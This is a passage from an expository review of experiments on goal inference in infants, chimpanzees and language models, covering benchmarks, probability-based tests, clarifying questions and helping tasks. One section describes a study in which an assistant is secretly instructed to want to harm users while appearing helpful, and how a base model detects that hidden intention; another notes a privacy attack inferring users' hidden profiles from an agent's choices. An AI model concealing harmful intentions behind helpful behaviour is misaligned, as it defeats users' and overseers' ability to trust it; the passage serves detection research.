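A failure can also show what someone wants to do *for* the person watching. In *Unwilling versus unable*, Behne, Carpenter and colleagues had a woman hand toys to babies. Sometimes she didn't hand one over, either because she was unwilling (for instance, she was teasing the baby with it) or because she was unable (for instance, she dropped it by accident). Babies aged 9, 12 and 18 months reacted more impatiently, by reaching or looking away, when she was unwilling. Six-month-olds showed no sign of telling the two cases apart.

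In *'Unwilling' versus 'unable'*, Call, Hare and colleagues (2004) tested whether chimpanzees respond differently to a person who is unwilling to give them food and one who is willing but unable. Without training, the chimpanzees produced more behaviours and left the testing station earlier when the person was unwilling. They got no food in either case, so the outcome alone can't explain the difference.

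This design is the closest of these to a chatbot's situation, because the subject interacts with the person instead of only watching. A user who doesn't supply a document may have tried to upload it and failed, or may have decided to keep it private. An assistant that can tell the difference should help with the upload if it failed and carry on without the document if the user chose to withhold it.

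Understanding what somebody wants doesn't guarantee a cooperative response. Tomasello (2005), in *Understanding and sharing intentions*, concluded that some primates understand more about intentional action than researchers had believed, but don't engage with others socially and culturally as human children do. Human toddlers also track goals long before they help appropriately, which they often don't do until well into their second year.

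### Rules about behaviour

Sceptics object that a subject could produce any of these results by following a rule about visible behaviour, without knowing that anyone has a goal. A baby might have learned that hands return to objects they have touched. A chimpanzee could see that the unwilling and unable people moved differently, and it might have learned that food rarely follows when a person pulls it back but often follows when a person fumbles.

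To test whether a subject is only following a simple rule, researchers change something that should matter to a mind-reader but not to a rule-follower, or the other way round. Swapping the toys separates the object from the path of the reach. Meltzoff replaced the person with a device that made the same movement. In another control, babies see an actor drop the back of her hand onto a toy, as if by accident, and don't treat the toy as her goal. Babies of 9 and 13 months who have watched one person choose a toy expect that person to choose it again, but have no such expectation of a different person, so they haven't merely learned that hands go to that toy. In a review of such controls, Woodward concludes that neither repeated contact with the object nor the way a reach draws attention to it readily explains the looking-time results.

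Each control eliminates one rule, and a sceptic can always propose a more complicated one. But a rule consistent with all the controls has to be something like "expect this particular agent to take the shortest available route to the object it chose before, unless it has wasted effort in the past", which is close to a description of having a goal. Whether the subject follows a rule then matters less than how far the rule extends to situations new to the subject.

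One proposed test for chimpanzees is designed so that such rules wouldn't help at all, although it concerns what people can see, not what they want. The chimpanzee tries on two mirrored visors that differ in colour or shape, only one of which it can see through. It then begs for food from two people, each wearing one of the visors. If it has never watched anybody else wear them, it has to draw on its own experience to tell which person can see it. Attempts with chimpanzees that had lived closely with people did not show that they could do this.

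The objection is harder to answer for a language model, because it has been trained on enormous numbers of descriptions of people acting on their goals, quite possibly including these experiments. It may therefore have learned rules that no baby has had time to learn. Changing the wording or the objects helps, but a model can still pass by applying a familiar pattern. A stronger control changes the scenario so that the familiar pattern gives the wrong answer.

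### The Baby Intuitions Benchmark

Gandhi's group turned the looking-time experiments into short animations that a computer model can take as input. Simple shapes stand for agents, objects, keys and barriers in a grid seen from above. Each episode has eight *familiarisation* trials, which show how an agent behaves, followed by a test trial with either an expected or an unexpected outcome.

The episode modelled on Woodward's experiment shows an agent going to the same one of two objects eight times, with that object always in roughly the same place. The objects then swap places. In the expected outcome, the agent takes a new route to its usual object. In the unexpected outcome, it goes to the usual place, where the other object now is. Wherever possible, the benchmark makes the unexpected outcome look more like the familiarisation trials than the expected outcome does. A model that only predicts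 a repeat of the earlier movements will therefore predict the expected outcome less accurately than the unexpected one.

A model doesn't look at anything for longer, so the researchers used its prediction error instead. At every step of the test trial, the model predicts what comes next, and the error e measures how far off it was. The surprise of the whole trial is the largest of these errors:

surprise = max(e₁, e₂, …, e_T)

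Suppose a model's errors are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2 in the expected outcome and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7 in the unexpected one. Its surprise is the largest error in each, 0.3 and 0.7, so it gets this pair right. Its score is the percentage of pairs it gets right, and guessing would give 50%. The researchers also tried averaging the errors, but this gave consistently lower scores, so using the maximum favours the models, if anything.

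They tested three small neural networks. BC-MLP and BC-RNN predicted the agent's next move (BC stands for "behaviour cloning"), and Video-RNN predicted the next frame of the video. BC-RNN and Video-RNN processed the familiarisation trials as a sequence. Before the test, they trained the models on up to 28,000 episodes that covered individual elements of the tasks, such as how barriers work and that agents have consistent preferences, but not the combinations that appeared in the test. These episodes showed only expected outcomes.

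The table sets the models' scores beside what infants did in the earlier experiments that inspired each task.

| Task | Infants in earlier experiments | BC-MLP | BC-RNN | Video-RNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent prefers an object, not a place | Expected this at 5 and 9 months | 26.3% | 48.3% | 47.6% |
| Preference belongs to one agent | Expected this at 9 and 13 months | 48.7% | 48.2% | 50.3% |
| Agent avoids a needless detour (both paths take equal time) | Expected efficient paths at 12 months | 99.1% | 99.1% | 99.9% |
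| No such expectation of an agent that wasted effort before | Formed no expectation | 73.8% | 56.5% | 50.1% |
| Agent ignores the key when there is no barrier | Understood pulling a cloth as a means at 12 months | 98.8% | 98.8% | 99.7% |
| Agent fetches the key only if a barrier blocks the object | Same experiment | 47.1% | 56.8% | 62.9% |

BC-MLP's score of 26.3% is more informative than a score near 50%, which would have suggested guessing. The model predicted that the agent would return to the same place, which is the rule Woodward's design was meant to detect. In about 70% of trials, the other two models predicted that the agent would go to the closer object, regardless of the preference it had shown.

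The scores of 99% do not show an understanding of efficient action, because the next row shows that Video-RNN rated a detour as just as unexpected from an agent that had always taken detours as from one that never had. It had learned that things in this world take short paths, and did not use the particular agent's past behavior. The tasks involving a key have a similar problem. A model that always predicts that the agent will go straight to the object will do very well when there is no barrier and badly when the agent needs the key. If the benchmark had included only the easier version of each task, all three models would have seemed to understand goals.

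The comparison with infants is indirect. The infants mostly watched live actors or richer animations, often with hands or faces, and each experiment tested one ability at a time. Babies may find it harder to understand bare shapes seen from above as agents. The scores also don't show how a current model would do, because the networks tested were small, dated from 2021, and had learned only from the benchmark's own animations. Gandhi's group mention a different approach, used on a similar benchmark called AGENT. There, a program built on the assumption that agents plan rationally infers the goal that best explains their actions. The concept of a goal is built into such a program, so its success would show that the tasks can be solved this way, but not that a network had learned to represent goals by itself.

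The benchmark keeps the most useful part of the infant experiments. It tests the model without asking it questions, by measuring how far an agent's behavior departs from the model's predictions. But the model only watches the agent and never has to do anything for it, whereas a chatbot has to reply to the person whose goal is in question.

### From actions back to answers

Later studies used models that can read, so researchers can describe an experiment to them and ask a question about it. *Vision Language Models See What You Want but Not What You See* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested 37 models that accept both pictures and text, using two sets of questions. IntentBench has 100 pictures, many showing ambiguous social situations, with questions about what people intend. PerspectBench has 241 tasks about what somebody else can see. Many are based on Jean Piaget's three-mountain task,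 in which a child looks at a miniature landscape and picks the photograph that shows another person's view of it. In the PerspectBench version, a doll faces a group of cans.

All 37 models did better than chance (about 25%) on intentions, and the best came close to the human score, but none did better than chance (about 29%) on perspective. The correlation between the two scores across models was 0.03. Larger models tended to do better on intentions, where size accounted for 28% of the variation in scores, but not on perspective.

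The perspective scores were significantly below chance, which, as with BC-MLP, suggests a consistent mistake. Gao's group argue that the models described the scene from their own viewpoint, as young children do, and that poor visual perception would instead have produced scores near 29%. This mistake could matter to users, because a person who faces a robot and asks for "the cup on the left" probably means the cup on the robot's right. A robot that doesn't account for this will get the goal wrong even if it understands requests well.

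The good results on intentions are harder to interpret. Gao's group acknowledge that the two sets differ in style, and that pictures like those in IntentBench may be more common in training data than dolls and cans. They also note that a viewer may recognise an intention from its usual surroundings, without considering the other person's point of view. A person standing at a stove with a pan usually intends to cook. A surface baseline, such as giving the models the questions and options without the pictures, would help here. The human score is also somewhat inflated, because the researchers rewrote any question that fewer than 80% of their 22 participants could answer. The models' answers are also still reports, even though the input is a picture.

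Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) went further in *CogToM* and presented the whole experiment as text. Their benchmark has 8,513 multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English, based on 46 kinds of task, including Meltzoff's. In their example, a man called Kazuha stands in front of some bamboo and swings a sword. He narrowly misses the bamboo and scratches a passing cat. The model has to choose whether it could achieve Kazuha's goal by cutting the bamboo with an axe, cracking a whip, killing the cat with a kitchen knife or performing a sword dance.

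This is an applied question because it asks for an action that would serve the goal rather than the goal itself. As in Meltzoff's study, the intended act never happens. The example also changes the tool, so the model can't succeed by picking the option that mentions a sword. But much of the original test is missing. The model reads that Kazuha believes he did not achieve his goal, whereas Meltzoff's adult gave no sign that he had failed. The children had to work out from the movements that the hand had "slipped", but here the writer already describes the swing as a near miss. The children also had to think of the act and perform it, while the model only has to choose it from four options. Finally, the example has no counterpart to the mechanical device. A branch that swings past the bamboo in the wind, for instance, would show whether the model finds goals where there are none.

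There are 105 of these questions. Two annotators chose the same answer for about 96% of them, so the right answer is usually clear to people. However, GPT-5.1 generated most of the benchmark's questions and answers, and was one of the 22 models tested. The researchers revised or discarded questions where human annotators disagreed with its answers, which removes mistakes but may leave questions that favor GPT-5.1.

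The strongest models, including GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, averaged more than 80% across the benchmark. But on questions about what another person sees, the median score was about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing. In one question, the model reads about a die with six pictures on its faces and must work out which face a person on the opposite side can see. This agrees with Gao's result and, because these questions contain no images, makes it less likely that trouble with images was the main cause of that result. However, in both studies the models had to answer before giving any explanation, and such problems are much easier for a model that can reason first.

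Another CogToM task is adapted from research in which toddlers had to hand an adult the food that she liked and they didn't. In the text version, Ayaka tastes carrots, broccoli and biscuits, enjoys only the broccoli, and asks for more. The model is told that it loves biscuits and hates broccoli, and must choose what to hand her. The models averaged about 60%, compared with about 95% on questions about someone with several desires at once, and Llama-2-7B, an old model, scored below 20%. This kind of question is a better test of whether a model keeps a user's goal apart from other preferences in the conversation, because one wrong answer is attractive in that it matches the preferences assigned to the model. Tong's group accept that written scenes are less realistic than the originals and that multiple choice may miss what happens in open-ended interaction.

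Eo and Lim (2026), in *Unveiling the Limits of Large Language Models in Inferring Pragmatic Meaning*, study non-verbal replies, but the replies come from a person in the story rather than from the model. One speaker asks or says something, and the other responds with silence, a facial expression or a movement. The model receives these in text as three dots, an emoji or a description in brackets. In one dialogue, A tells B to write ten pages of a report every day, and B points to a broken laptop. The model then picks the best of five interpretations. The correct one is that B is indirectly saying it can't be done.

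People chose the right interpretation 99% of the time when the reply was in words and 91% when it was nonverbal. The models, from 2024 and 2025, dropped much further. GPT-4o fell from 82% to 46%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 94% to 54%, and the best model, Qwen2.5-72B, from 94% to 76%. On average, the models interpreted 67% of movements, 51% of facial expressions and 45% of silences correctly, compared with 20% for guessing.

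These numbers may overstate how often the models misunderstood the people. Most of their errors were literal or vague descriptions, such as "A is asking a question, and B is not responding to it." A model that chose this true statement may have missed the refusal, or may have preferred the option that was certain to be correct. Showing the models a few solved examples improved their answers substantially, but they may have learned either to interpret silence or merely which type of answer was scored as correct.

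A different response would help separate these explanations. The model could play A, ask B for help moving house at the weekend, and receive only three dots in reply. If it then says not to worry and that it will ask somebody else, it has acted on the refusal without describing it. If it starts arranging a time, it has missed the refusal or ignored it. Giving the same reply after a different question, such as whether B minds if A opens a window, would show whether the model was responding to what B meant or treating every silence as a no.

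## Choices and probabilities that reveal what a language model has inferred

When a model wrongly predicts how somebody will react, it may have inferred the person's mental state incorrectly, or inferred it correctly and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. One question per story can't distinguish these mistakes. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) therefore asks three questions about each story, each building on the one before.

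### Three questions about one story

In one story, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks up the can in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model answers three questions: whether Mary is likely to know about the mould (awareness), whether she will pay for the chips or report the mould (behaviour), and, after being told that she paid, whether that was reasonable (judgement). Mary can't see into the can, so she doesn't know about the mould, will probably pay, and acts reasonably in doing so. The story never mentions what she sees or believes, so the model has to infer that the can hides its contents.

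These stories test what people know rather than what they want, but the same design would work for goals. For the birdhouse messages, the three questions could be what the sender wants, which of two replies they would prefer, and whether a reply full of criticism was considerate.

SimpleToM has 1,147 stories from ten everyday settings. Language models drafted 3,600, and the researchers kept only those that three human annotators judged valid in every respect. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The current version of the paper covers 21 models. The newest, GPT-5, is more than a year old.

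| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

The last three models in the table reason before they answer, which reduces the drop but doesn't remove it. GPT-4o scored far below chance on judgement because it usually called actions like Mary's unreasonable. They would have been unreasonable if the characters had known the information given to the model.

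Gu and colleagues then tried to help three of the models. Telling GPT-4o to consider everyone's mental state made almost no difference, but asking it to think step by step raised its score to 62.8% on behaviour and 39.2% on judgement. One failure shows why this didn't help more. Emily carries a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside, and the model has to predict what a neighbour who sees her will do. GPT-4o reasoned at length that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control, without considering that the neighbour couldn't know about the snake.

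Putting the awareness question and the model's own answer to it before the next question worked better. This reminder raised GPT-4o's behaviour score to 82.8% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to 96.9%. Claude could evidently predict what unaware shoppers do, and its earlier mistakes came from not taking Mary's ignorance into account. The reminder also raised Claude's judgement score to 84.1%, but it raised Llama-3.1-405B's only from 10.0% to 25.8%. Llama may be unable to use Mary's ignorance to judge her fairly, or it may interpret "was that reasonable?" as "is it a good idea to buy mouldy chips?"

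The design also has a weakness that affects all these scores. The main character is unaware in every story, so the right answer to the awareness question is always "no", and the right answer to the judgement question is always "reasonable". A model biased towards answering "no" will therefore score well on awareness even if it hasn't inferred what the character knows. This may be why Llama-3.2-1B scored 91.8% on awareness while the larger Llama-3.2-3B scored 62.1%. Similarly, a model that tends to find fault will score badly on judgement even if it has inferred that Mary is unaware. Adding stories in which she has noticed the mould would reverse the right answers and reveal both biases.

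### What the gap between the scores measures

Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, turn the contrast into a number:

gap = accuracy on explicit questions − accuracy on applied questions

They measured it for three fairly small models on SimpleToM, OpenToM and DynToM. On SimpleToM, the applied score combines behaviour and judgement. In OpenToM, the explicit questions ask how a character feels about an event, and the applied ones ask what follows from the character's point of view. For example, Amir watches somebody move a scarf out of a basket, and the model has to say whether the basket is now less full from his perspective. DynToM follows characters through five scenes. Its explicit questions ask what somebody believes, feels or intends in one scene, and its applied questions ask how these states relate to each other or change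 between scenes.

| Benchmark (approximate score from guessing) | Model | Explicit | Applied | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleToM (50%) | Qwen-2.5-7B | 83.4% | 62.4% | 21.0 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 27.5% | 71.9 |
| | GPT-oss-20B | 100.0% | 36.4% | 63.6 |
| OpenToM (25%) | Qwen-2.5-7B | 46.5% | 38.0% | 8.5 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 46.1% | 40.9% | 5.2 |
| | GPT-oss-20B | 35.1% | 35.9% | −0.8 |
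| DynToM (14%) | Qwen-2.5-7B | 30.5% | 37.8% | −7.3 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 29.6% | 15.9% | 13.7 |
| | GPT-oss-20B | 16.6% | 11.7% | 4.9 |

A small gap can mean that a model does poorly on both kinds of question. GPT-oss, for example, has a gap of only 4.9 points on DynToM because it does little better than guessing on either kind. Saxena and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both scores.

The gap also means different things on different benchmarks. On SimpleToM, the answer to the behaviour question depends on the answer to the awareness question. On OpenToM, Amir's feelings about the scarf don't affect how full the basket is, so a model could fail one question and pass the other without failing to apply what it had recognised. The applied questions in DynToM are just harder questions about mental states.

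The scoring method can also affect the measured gap. For Llama-3.1-8B on SimpleToM, Saxena and colleagues report a gap of 71.9 points, while the figures from Gu and colleagues imply one of about 42. This may be because Saxena and colleagues didn't have the model write an answer. They calculated the probability the model assigned to each option's text and took the more probable option. Because they added up the log-probabilities of all the words without adjusting for length, this method tends to favour shorter options.

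The study doesn't settle whether the gap arises because the models lack some of the reasoning needed to get from a mental state to a prediction, or because they have the relevant knowledge but don't apply it consistently. Reminding Llama of its own answer about awareness raised its behaviour score on SimpleToM from 28.9% to 63.2%, which means much of that failure was recoverable. Briefly retraining a small set of added weights on an answered example raised the score only to 37.1%, and combining the two methods raised it to 69.7%.

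But the gains didn't carry over to judgement. Adding an answered behaviour question to the prompt raised Llama's behaviour score to 66.0% but lowered its judgement score from 26.2% to 14.0%. The example may have shown the model which kind of option counts as correct, rather than teaching it to take Mary's point of view, which should have raised both scores. Every kind of help raised GPT-oss's judgement score from its initial 3.1%, but never to the 50% that guessing would give.

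A model can infer a mental state correctly and still fail an applied question about it, because the answer also takes common sense and other reasoning. In one control on DynToM, the models received a table with the correct belief, emotion, intention and action for each scene. Overall accuracy rose only from 35.7% to 42.2% for Qwen and from 19.7% to 22.0% for Llama, so most of the errors must have had another cause, such as trouble comparing the scenes or using the table.

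The same control would be useful in a test of users' goals. Suppose a model picks the wrong reply for the proud builder of the birdhouse. The researcher can add to the prompt that the sender wants praise and run the test again. If the model still picks the wrong reply, it either doesn't know which reply suits that goal or can't act on that knowledge. If it now picks the right one, it either hadn't inferred the goal from the original message or had inferred it but not used it, and the choices alone can't show which.

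### Comparing how likely a text is under two hypotheses

The probabilities a model gives to the options in a multiple-choice question contain more information than its choice. Researchers can also calculate the probability of a whole text, even one the model would never have written, by multiplying the probabilities the model gives each token given the text before it. Because the product is extremely small, they add the logarithms of the probabilities instead.

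To compare two hypotheses about who wrote a text x, the researcher puts a description of each possible author in front of it and calculates the log-likelihood ratio:

Λ(x) = log P(x | description A) − log P(x | description B)

A positive ratio means that the model assigns the text a higher probability with author A as its writer. If there are several texts by the same author, the researcher adds up their ratios.

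Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, used this method to identify an assistant's secret intention. Positive ratios favour "secretly harmful" over "secretly friendly". Two of the example answers come from an assistant that secretly wants to harm the user, and their ratios of +0.7 and +1.1 add up to +1.8. The two matching answers from a secretly friendly assistant have ratios of −1.4 and −0.5, which add up to −1.9. Both sums have the correct sign, though Amram chose examples that the method separates fairly well.

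Amram found that these scores are too large, and that for this pair of hypotheses they should be multiplied by about 0.3. Without that correction, a sum of 1.8 would mean that the harmful assistant is e^1.8, or about 6, times as likely as the other to give these two answers. If both assistants were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the harmful one wrote them would be 86%. The correction reduces the sum to 0.54 and the probability to about 63%.

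Adding up more answers helps because the real difference between two authors grows in proportion to the number of answers, while random variation grows only with its square root. If the ratios are independent and normally distributed, a method with an AUC of 0.62 on single answers should reach about 0.95 on sets of thirty. Amram's results are close to this.

### The secretly harmful assistant

The answers came from Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model trained to act as an assistant. In some runs, it received hidden instructions stating that it secretly wanted to harm the user but had no opportunity to, and should therefore behave helpfully and honestly. In others, the instructions stated that it secretly wanted to become the user's closest friend, or it received no special instructions. Each version gave four answers to each of 300 everyday dilemmas, such as what to do when a cashier hands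 over $20 too much.

Amram then removed every answer that contained words such as "harm" or "secret", and every answer that a judge model found harmful or different from an ordinary assistant's. The secret desire didn't show in behaviour either. On separate questions where harm would have been easy, the judge found 5.8% of answers harmful, the same rate as without the hidden instructions.

A *base model*, which has learned to continue text but hasn't yet been trained as an assistant, scored the remaining answers. It read each answer in a transcript, below a short description of the assistant. For comparison, Amram showed both sets of instructions to GPT-4.1 and the Olmo assistant, asked them which assistant had written each answer, and added up their leanings in the same way.

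Across thirty answers, the base model distinguished the secretly harmful assistant from the ordinary one with an AUC of 0.94. GPT-4.1 scored 0.48, no better than guessing, and the Olmo assistant scored 0.36, which means it tended to rank the two in the wrong order. When distinguishing the harmful assistant from the friendly one, the base model scored 0.88 and the better of the two prompted classifiers scored 0.64.

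The 0.88 result is more informative about intentions, because both assistants in that comparison had secret instructions of the same form. A base model can partly separate a harmful assistant from an ordinary one just by detecting that the harmful one has unusual instructions. When the description was only that the assistant had some hidden intention, the AUC for separating the harmful assistant from the ordinary one was still 0.95. The same description also perfectly separated an assistant told to love owls from the ordinary one, although a love of owls is not a hidden intention. The content of the description still matters, because descriptions of owl-lovers and train-lovers hardly separated the harmful assistant from the ordinary one.

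Amram also had the assistants continue sequences of numbers. The base model could not distinguish the harmful assistant from the friendly one using these sequences (0.52), but it could distinguish an assistant that loved owls from one that loved trains (0.96). Number sequences can therefore carry traces of some hidden instructions, but apparently not of instructions to be harmful or friendly.

An investigator would usually face a harder task than choosing between two candidates. With six possible sets of instructions, the base model picked the right one 50% of the time from ten answers and 56% from thirty, compared with 17% for guessing. The signal was also detectable by a model from a different developer, the base model of Qwen2.5-7B, which reached 0.82 on Olmo's answers when separating harmful from ordinary cases.

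The results support the case against relying on a model's replies to direct questions. The clearest evidence comes from the Olmo assistant, because Amram tested it both ways. With the real instructions placed before each answer, the assistant's probabilities separated harmful from ordinary cases with an AUC of 0.97 on single answers. When Amram gave it the same instructions and asked it who wrote the answers, it scored 0.36 on sets of thirty.

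However, this doesn't show that the assistant detects an author's intention as it reads. Its probabilities reflect how it writes under each set of instructions, and the researcher detects the intention by comparing them. The same objection applies to linear probes. It is also unclear what the signal consists of. Answer length explains very little of it, and a surface baseline would help show how much comes from word choice.

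All the models had about 7 billion parameters, and the assistants got their intentions from an instruction rather than from training. An intention acquired in training might leave different traces.

### Turning the method towards users

The hidden intention in Amram's study belongs to an assistant, so adapting the method to users would mean scoring a user's words under descriptions of that user. A researcher could compare the probability a model assigns to the birdhouse message after "this person wants praise" and after "this person wants criticism". This comparison would need real senders whose goals the researcher knows from other evidence, several wordings of each description, and vague descriptions such as "this person wants something particular" as a control. It would also need enough text from each person. Thirty answers from one assistant are easy to collect, but a user may send only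 one message, and their goal can change between messages.

Even a good result would show only that the model knows how people with different goals write. To find out whether the goal affects the reply, the researcher can instead calculate the log-probability of two replies, one praising the birdhouse and one listing its flaws, after each sender's message. Suppose that after the proud message the praise scores −40 and the criticism −46, a preference of 6 for praise. After the message from the sender who wants criticism, the scores are −43 and −45, a preference of 2. The model would choose praise for both senders, but its preference for praise is weaker by 4 for the sender who wants criticism, a difference that its choices alone would not reveal. The effects of the replies' length and style cancel out because the same two replies are scored both times. The two senders' messages would still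 have to be well matched.

A third option is to score a statement of the goal itself. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, do this for users, though as a way of training a model and not as a test of what it has inferred. They work with a simulated customer who has a definite goal, such as a particular change to an order, but describes it vaguely. A model may ask the customer a question, and its reward is

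R = [log P(goal | dialogue, question, answer) − log P(goal | dialogue)] / L

where L is the number of tokens in the written goal. If a goal of 20 tokens has a log-probability of −50 before the exchange and −30 after it, R is 1. On average, each token of the true goal has become e, or about 2.7, times as probable.

The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to ask questions on behalf of an agent that carries out the customer's request. The agent succeeded on 15.4% of tasks without questions and 17.8% with them. When the researchers instead trained the same model on a judge's opinion of how good its questions were, the agent succeeded on 13.2%. The test had only 165 tasks, so these differences amount to a few tasks each.

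The reward is flawed as evidence about representation because, if the customer's answer repeats part of the written goal, the goal becomes more probable even to a model that merely copies words. The term for the dialogue before the question is more useful, because it measures how probable the model finds the goal given what the customer has said so far. A researcher could compare it with the same term for another customer's goal. If the model consistently finds each customer's own goal more probable than somebody else's, by more than shared wording would predict, it has inferred something about that customer without anyone asking it to name the goal.

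### Clarifying questions as evidence

The questions a model asks can also be a measure, since they show what it treats as undecided. A model that asks whether the person who built the birdhouse wants feedback or just wanted to share the news seems to have considered both goals. But if it asks everyone this, including people who have already made clear what they want, it has learned a polite habit and inferred nothing about the sender. A test should therefore include messages with obvious goals as well as ambiguous ones, and measure how much more often the model asks about the ambiguous ones.

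When a model asks no questions, the result is hard to interpret. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) gave models planning problems in which a person had stated only some of their goals. The models also saw the plan the person expected, which contained clues to the other goals. None of the models asked a question, but the prompt told them to list all the person's goals, so they had good reason to answer at once. They had also inferred many of the unstated goals. In problems about planetary rovers, Qwen3.5-27B named 75% of them and gave a complete and correct list in 52% of cases. In problems about satellites, it named 55%, but only 12% of its lists were entirely right. Prompting models to ask questions first improved the results considerably in some types of problem.

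One way to score a model's clarifying questions is to remove a detail from a complete request and see whether the model asks for it. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) uses such omitted details, which are hidden from the assistant, for both training and evaluation. *Clarify-Then-Search* (2026) checks questions about search requests against a hidden intent. When models could ask only one question, 60% to 70% of their questions drew no usable information because the hidden intent didn't cover what they asked about.

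*CLAIM* (2026) scores a question by how much a simulated user's answer reduces uncertainty about the final response. It measures uncertainty as entropy, which is 1 bit when two responses are equally likely and about 0.47 bits when one has a 90% chance. A question that moves the models from the first case to the second scores 0.53 bits. A developer can use this score to find which questions make a difference, but the score is just as high if the models become 90% sure of the wrong response. Deng's reward avoids this problem because it measures movement towards the true goal.

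Some systems choose their questions by explicitly representing possible users. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), the agent takes each hypothesis about what the user meant, plays a user with that intention, and forecasts the answer to a candidate question. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) has a model write down a plausible version of the user's goal and then scores possible next actions by their probability. The written goals and role-played answers still come from asking the model, but a researcher could compare the forecasts with real users' later answers and check whether the forecast for a particular user fits that user better than it fits others.

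A model can also reveal what it has inferred when it decides something the user left open. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) uses this to attack the privacy of users whose agent keeps hidden information about them. If somebody asks the agent for a restaurant without mentioning diet and it suggests a vegetarian one, the attacker hypothesizes that the agent's hidden information describes the user as vegetarian. The same suggestion would reveal nothing if the request had mentioned vegetarian food.

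The approach works for goals as well as diets. If a person asks for a route to the coast without giving a reason, the model may suggest the fastest road or the prettiest one, and the choice suggests whether it has inferred that the trip is an errand or an outing. One reply is weak evidence, since the model might suggest the pretty road to everybody. The researcher has to send the same request after conversations that hint at an errand, an outing or neither, and see whether the route changes.

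## Helping tasks scored by the person's real goal

In a helping task, a person, or a program that simulates one, works towards a goal that the researcher knows and the assistant doesn't. The assistant watches and may act, and its score depends on whether its actions serve that goal. Researchers can therefore check whether the assistant's guess about the goal is right and whether its help is useful. The route a model suggests may reveal its guess about a trip, but not whether the guess is right or the route is useful.

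Suppose someone takes two plates out of a cupboard, and an assistant fetches two forks. This saves the person a trip if they are setting the table, but gives them two more things to deal with if they are packing to move house. The assistant never has to describe the goal, although some of the systems below write down a guess before they act.

### Inferring a goal from actions

Many assistants of this kind rely on the same formula:

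P(goal | actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(a₁ | s₁, goal) × P(a₂ | s₂, goal) × …

The left side is the probability of a goal given the person's actions so far. P(goal) is the goal's probability before the person acted. Each remaining factor is the probability that someone with this goal would take action a in situation s. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so each goal's result must be divided by the sum for all the goals to get a probability.

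People don't always take the best action, so the model assumes only that they favour better ones:

P(a | s, goal) ∝ exp(β × value of a for the goal)

The person acts at random if β is 0 and almost always chooses the best action if β is very large. With two actions worth 1 and 0, a β of about 0.85 means the person picks the better one 70% of the time.

Suppose goals A and B are equally probable at first, and each of the first three actions the assistant sees has a probability of 0.7 under A and 0.3 under B. After one action, the probability of A is (0.5 × 0.7)/(0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.70. The second action raises it to 0.49/0.58, or 0.84, and the third to 0.343/0.370, or 0.93. A fourth action with a probability of 0.3 under A and 0.7 under B would lower it back to 0.84.

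The calculation treats each action as independent evidence. But someone who takes three steps down a corridor has probably made only one decision, so an assistant that counts each step separately will be too confident about the person's goal.

It also divides all the probability among the goals on the list, so if the real goal is missing, the probability of a wrong one can still approach 1. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick. A language model keeps proposing goals, such as opening the oven, until no more than 5% of its proposals have come up only once. The robot then compares the joystick's direction with the movement each goal would require. It starts to help when the probability of one goal passes 0.8, which in the example above would be after the second action. Even then it contributes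 only a tenth of the movement, so the person can easily overrule it. If the joystick points away from what every listed goal requires, the robot stops helping. This last rule matters because the 5% threshold measures only whether the language model has mostly stopped producing new goals, and it may never propose the one the person has.

### The cost of helping too early

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, trained small models to make this inference in a single step. In one of their tasks, a simulated person on a ten-by-ten grid wants to put two of eight coloured objects side by side. That makes 28 possible goals. At every step, the model names two candidate pairs and gives each a probability, and a separate planning program uses these to move a helper. The researchers measure the benefit as

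speed-up = T_alone/T_helped − 1

where T is the time the person takes to finish. If a task takes 60 steps alone and 50 with the helper, the speed-up is 20%. A helper that gets in the way has a negative speed-up.

In training, a model received a higher reward when the goals it proposed made the person's actions probable, with a bonus for spreading probability over several goals. The training didn't use the true goals. On the grid, the two trained models produced speed-ups of 23.0% and 24.5%, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash produced none. The large models' guesses kept changing, so the helper turned back and forth and never picked up an object before the task ended.

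This comparison favours the trained models. Only their prompt included the fact that the person always goes to the nearer of the two objects first. The large models also had to answer without reasoning first, because the helper has to act in real time. In a simulated household, where the person might be setting a table or filling a dishwasher, the differences were smaller. Gemini-3-Flash achieved 17.7%, GPT-5.2 9.4%, and the best trained model, based on Qwen3-4B, 19.1%. The same Qwen model without the training achieved 2.3%, and a helper that pursued random goals slowed the person down by 2.2%.

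Helping early saves the most time if the guess about the person's goal is right, but a wrong guess makes the helper fetch things the person doesn't want. In the household tasks, the trained Qwen model's speed-up fell from 19.1% to 10.3% in a variant that could name only its single best guess. In a variant without the bonus for spreading its belief, it fell to 5.2%, which the researchers attribute to the model becoming sure of one goal too soon. A multiple-choice question about the goal would miss much of this, because a right answer gets the same credit whether or not the model had good reason to be confident.

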